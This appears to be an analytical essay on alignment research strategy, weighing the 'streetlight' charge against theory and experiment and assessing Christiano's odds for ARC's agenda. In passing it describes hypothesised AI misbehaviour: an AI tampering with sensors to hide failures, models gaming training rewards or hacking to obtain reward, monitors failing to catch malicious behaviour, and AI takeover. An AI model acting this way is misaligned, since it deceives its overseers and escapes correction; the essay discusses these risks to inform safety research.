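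ARC is now looking for someone to lead its use of automation. This work is easier to automate than it was in 2022, because ARC now compares its estimators with sampling, and a computer can calculate the score. An AI system could try thousands of estimators on the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo and keep those whose estimates come closest to the network's true accuracy. Some of these would probably be disguised forms of sampling or have the answer hidden in their code, so someone at ARC would have to read them to check.

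## The streetlight charge, against theory and against experiment

The streetlight charge is the accusation that researchers chose a problem because it is easy to work on, not because the answer lies there. Researchers invite it when they study an easier problem than the one they care about. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

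Applied to alignment, the argument is that researchers pick problems they can make progress on rather than the problems that will decide whether powerful AI is safe, so their work doesn't reduce the risk. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because solving an easy problem sometimes helps people solve a harder one. Anyone who makes the charge also has to argue that the work won't help with the harder problems. Experimenters and theorists have both made this charge against each other.

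### Against theory

In 2017 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared machine learning theorists to people who look for their car keys under a streetlight when they know they lost them elsewhere. He was replying on Facebook to Ali Rahimi, another researcher, who had told a conference that machine learning had become "alchemy" because people used methods they didn't understand. LeCun said a preference for theory had already done damage. Training a neural network is like walking downhill in a landscape with many valleys, and nobody could guarantee that the walk would end in a good one. Many researchers preferred convex methods, where the landscape is a single bowl and every downhill walk ends at the bottom. By LeCun's account, this preference led the field to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked.

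LeCun added that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. (The computer, also on his list, is a poor example because Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.) But neural networks gained acceptance because anybody could run them and competing methods on the same task and compare the errors, which nobody can yet do with a superhuman AI.

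Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher, argued against theoretical safety work in *Safety as a Scientific Pursuit* (2024). He worries more that theorists don't collect evidence and change their minds than that they choose easy problems. For example, if theorists fear that AI will suddenly become much more capable, he would study the sudden changes that already occur in today's networks and see which findings also apply to that case.

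He grants theory a place in some cases. Experiments may be a waste of time if all the important risks lie beyond a sharp break that researchers can't observe in current systems. Theory also deserves more effort if dangerous systems are close and researchers know what the problems are but have no idea how to solve them. His example of suitable work is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of the AI that guards the diamond.

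In a forum comment, McGrath wrote that most of the work on solving ELK was not particularly useful and often reinvented existing methods. He would prefer to study the central difficulty through a more tractable project, such as extracting new scientific knowledge from a model like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Strong chess players could test the extracted ideas, which would supply the missing feedback. But nobody trained AlphaZero to please a judge it could fool, so this project would leave out ELK's problem of tampered cameras.

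In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical, measured by either hours or credit. She was sceptical of most of the theoretical alignment research she had seen. Her main exception was ARC, where she disclosed a "massive conflict of interest" because Christiano is her husband.

Their doubts are common in the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed researchers about what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. The answers varied widely, but one of the most common was that the movement had relied too much on theoretical argument.

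ARC has also acknowledged a drawback of its own method. Its researchers reject an algorithm if they can tell any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. This lets them discard most ideas on paper, but they may miss strategies that work because realistic models have some helpful structure. A theorist who judged the simplex algorithm only by its worst case, for example, would have rejected it even though it works well in practice.

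### Against experiment

The best-known version of the charge from the other side is *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the theorist John Wentworth. He claims that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival.

He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. Everybody can see his results, though they can't easily measure whether he has made humanity safer.

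To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 researchers divide evenly between hard and easy problems. After a year, 10% of those on hard problems have results, compared with 80% of those on easy ones. If funders renew only the grants that produced results, 5 researchers remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones, which puts 89% of the remaining field on easy problems.

Wentworth concedes that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. His model may explain why a field fills up with easy problems, but it gives no reason to think they are unimportant. He assumes they are and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

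Wentworth also thinks that people flinch away from hard problems. Another imaginary newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI which tampers with its sensors could hide its failures completely. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She then justifies this by saying, for example, that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that an easier version would still be useful. This surely happens, but people making real progress on a hard problem say the same things, so giving these reasons doesn't show that someone has flinched.

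His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, because he finds that they see ways to approach the hard problems. This might help, but if funders reward visible results, they will reward these recruits for easy results too.

Wentworth's examples don't divide neatly into theory and experiment. His example of a hard problem, ELK, came from theorists, but so did his example of an easy one, debate. Debate also has a hard part, obfuscated arguments, which its theorists had known about for years when he wrote.

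*What just happened?* (2026), by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a real case that resembles Bob's. Around 2018, theorists had three main proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check. These were debate; Christiano's iterated amplification, which combined many AI systems that each imitate a person into a more capable one; and Jan Leike's proposal to use AI to help people evaluate other AI. According to the essay, the merits of these proposals "were immediately decoupled" from the engineering their inventors did, which was RLHF, or training on people's preferences.

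RLHF began with simple behaviours in toy environments and led to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The essay objects that someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same work. Christiano has argued that RLHF wasn't very important to ChatGPT, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect. If he is right, RLHF did less to speed up AI than the essay claims, but that wouldn't show that RLHF made progress on supervising superhuman systems.

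The same complaint applies to theory. ARC's estimates for random networks can also help train networks, so the outside review *ARC's research agenda* calls this result "as much a capability advance as a safety one".

Cotra partly agrees with Wentworth about experiments. She thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be, because many of the people doing it saw the problem differently and worked on difficulties she considered less central.

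### When tractability is a good reason

Choosing a problem partly because you can solve it is sensible as long as you also consider what the solution would be worth. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of success and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth. Another has a 1% chance and would reduce it by a tenth. The expected reduction is 0.05% for the easy project and 0.1% for the hard one, so the hard one is twice as good. If the hard project's chance of success is really 0.1%, the easy one is five times as good. A researcher who considered only tractability or only importance would choose the worse project in one of these two cases.

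Many of the "core" problems are also not yet defined well enough to work on. "We have no idea what is going on inside neural networks" is an observation. To make progress, somebody has to turn it into a narrower, definite question, such as how to make a model forget particular training data. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, grew out of that observation, and very able researchers in the field have reached many dead ends.

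Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, Christiano replied with a list that included 27 disagreements. Wentworth treats sensor tampering as the central problem in ELK. Critics reply that the worst-case version of ELK isn't about any AI system that could plausibly exist. At least some of these people must be wrong, and a researcher who ignores tractability to work on a supposed core problem may spend years on the wrong one.

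Theorists can also end up under a streetlight in this way. By one account, MIRI thought there were several problems that somebody had to solve, and it concentrated on decision theory around 2012 because that was the easiest one to hire for.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

Papers and theorems can't show whether a simplification was sensible, because streetlighting produces plenty of both. Suppose a research programme is equally likely to be a sensible simplification or streetlighting. If sensible programmes publish a result in 80% of years and streetlighting ones in 90%, a year with a publication lowers the chance that the programme is sensible from 50% to 47%. Suppose also that a method developed on the easy problem later works on a harder version in 30% of sensible programmes and 3% of streetlighting ones. Seeing that happen would raise the chance from 50% to 91%.

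Success on a harder version of a problem is therefore much better evidence than another success on the easy version, but only if the problem is harder in the relevant way. RLHF made impressive progress from toy environments to large language models, but still on tasks that people can judge. The theorists' proposals were meant for the move to tasks that people can't judge.

Failure on a simplified problem can also be informative. If nobody can solve it, it has probably kept something difficult from the original, though not necessarily the difficulty that matters. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares described MIRI's research in 2015 as a search for what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. By this measure, AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, is a better choice than another set of random networks, because ARC has already beaten sampling on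 some random networks.

It also helps if researchers say in advance what would make them stop. Bob never has to stop, because he can always find another small result. The researchers who ran the 2019 debate trials, by contrast, became less hopeful after they encountered obfuscated arguments.

None of this evidence will settle an argument quickly, because a sensible simplification may take ten years to prove useful and can look exactly like streetlighting until then. Researchers can at least state in advance how likely they think their simplifications are to prove useful, so that others can see what they are relying on.

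### Christiano's bet

Christiano did this when he explained his return in *Returning to ARC*. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and he considers ARC the most promising backup plan if they do.

He sorts most current alignment research into three categories and expects the efforts within each to fail together:

- Some researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. All of their methods could fail if very capable models learn to do whatever training seems likely to reward, however developers arrange the training.
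- Others build monitoring and controls to prevent malicious behaviour. These could fail once people can't recognise such behaviour even when somebody points it out.
- Others try to detect misalignment. They may succeed and find that nobody knows how to fix it.

He thinks this work is valuable and will have gained some time even if it fails. But he expects it to gain months or years, not decades, and expects that time to come during a crisis, when few people can attend to ambitious new ideas. He would therefore do some of that thinking now.

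McGrath would use failures in current systems as a guide. Christiano doubts that researchers can learn much more about new methods from them. He argues that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that hacks into Hugging Face to get a reward and one that tries to take over the US government, because the second only needs to be smarter. He may be right about the motive, but researchers could still study failures to learn which safeguards fail first.

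He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of AI takeover by "a couple percent" in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He points out that if every project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the total effect would be large. Thirty independent projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would reduce it from 20% to about 11%.

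### What the estimate depends on

Apart from the smaller benefits, Christiano's estimate is the product of three numbers: the chance that ARC succeeds, the share of the risk that success would remove, and the share of that success that depends on ARC doing the work now. He puts the first at 10%, so the other two have to multiply to 20% to give a reduction of 2%. For example, success might remove half of the risk, and 40% of the chance of success might depend on ARC doing the work now.

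He doesn't give figures for these two. He writes that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that he is confident of this after thinking about alignment for a very long time, and he promises to write more about why ARC might succeed. Readers can check ARC's progress on small networks, but they mostly have to trust his judgement about the value of success. Half of the estimate depends on that judgement, and results at ARC won't test it for years.

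The 20–30% figure doesn't appear in the product, but it limits how much a backup plan can achieve. Suppose that existing methods break down with a probability of 25% and that an AI takeover follows in 40% of those cases. Breakdown then accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points of risk. If ARC's methods help only in those cases, a 10% chance of success can remove at most one point, and Christiano's estimate of 0.4 points is 40% of that maximum. If the chance of breakdown were only 10%, the maximum would be 0.4 points. His estimate would then hold only if success removed all of the risk from breakdown and depended entirely on the work ARC does now.

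The smaller benefits are also hard to estimate. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another ARC researcher said that, for him, the best case for the agenda was the intermediate goal of a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought this framework would quite likely be useful for something, much as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be. Wentworth would probably recognise this as one of Carol's justifications, although the intermediate goal is not easy.

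### The chance of finding out soon

Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability it will know within 6 to 12 months. This doesn't change the 19.6%, but it puts less time at risk, because researchers who learn after a year that a plan is hopeless can spend the following years on something else. His claim would be stronger if he had put a number on "significant" or named the result that would persuade him to stop.

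He comes close to naming one in his replies to readers. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does, and that explaining the networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

One reader replied that he had already done it, with a tool that computes the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights. He kept the code private but posted a summary written by an AI model. It gives the accuracy as 0.953019, the same as the figure from random sampling. The match is suspicious because sampling would need more than 100 billion lists to be reliable to six decimal places. The two figures probably come from the same lists, in which case the tool may have counted the network's mistakes on a sample instead of predicting them. The episode shows why ARC needs a definition of "mechanistic", but also that a target this specific lets others find the flaws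 in a stranger's claim to have reached it.

### Matolcsi's lower odds

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi gave ARC's ambitious agenda a "~0%" chance of success. If the rest of Christiano's calculation stays the same, a 1% chance would reduce the risk from 20% to 19.96%, and a 0.1% chance would reduce it to 19.996%.

Matolcsi went so low partly because of ARC and partly because of himself. He compared the agenda to a bridge across the Atlantic. One team was laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, another was building the approach road in New York by working out how to use explanations that didn't exist yet, and nobody knew what would go in between. A former insider, he also made the streetlight charge, fearing that ARC's algorithmic tasks would sidestep the questions that worried him most.

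But he added that if the probability were any higher, the stakes would oblige him to work at ARC, so he had to keep his gut estimate. This isn't a good reason for a low number, because other safety jobs also offer a small chance of preventing the same catastrophe. A 1% chance at ARC would oblige him to work there only if it was better than his alternatives.

The two men were also judging different plans. The Alignment Research Center says much of what it now considers central came after Matolcsi's posts. When Christiano answered him in 2026, Matolcsi thanked him and said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage. His ~0% is therefore a judgement of the 2025 agenda, not the current one.

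### Whether current methods already fail

Some readers of *Returning to ARC* thought Christiano was too generous to existing methods. One pointed out that, by his own account, today's models are not aligned with what people intend. The reader asked how there could be a 70–80% chance that the methods will work on superhuman systems if they don't work on current ones.

Christiano answered that he uses "break down" to mean that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Current models misbehave but don't take over, and he thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

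The reader was not persuaded, arguing that most of what companies call alignment is reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour. He saw no method in use that had a chance of scaling much further. He added, without giving figures, that recent security incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates across companies' models, although the companies invest very different amounts in alignment. If he is right, the chance of breakdown is far above 30%, and a backup plan is worth more than Christiano claims, provided it has the same chance of success.

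In his answer, Christiano also gives what he calls one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, the bottleneck is careful implementation, and a theorist at ARC is looking in the wrong place.

This may be why he doesn't recommend ARC's approach to everyone. In a footnote, he writes that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now believes it should make up the large majority of alignment work. He asks for "a bit of effort" on fundamentally new methods, including the one he has returned to lead.
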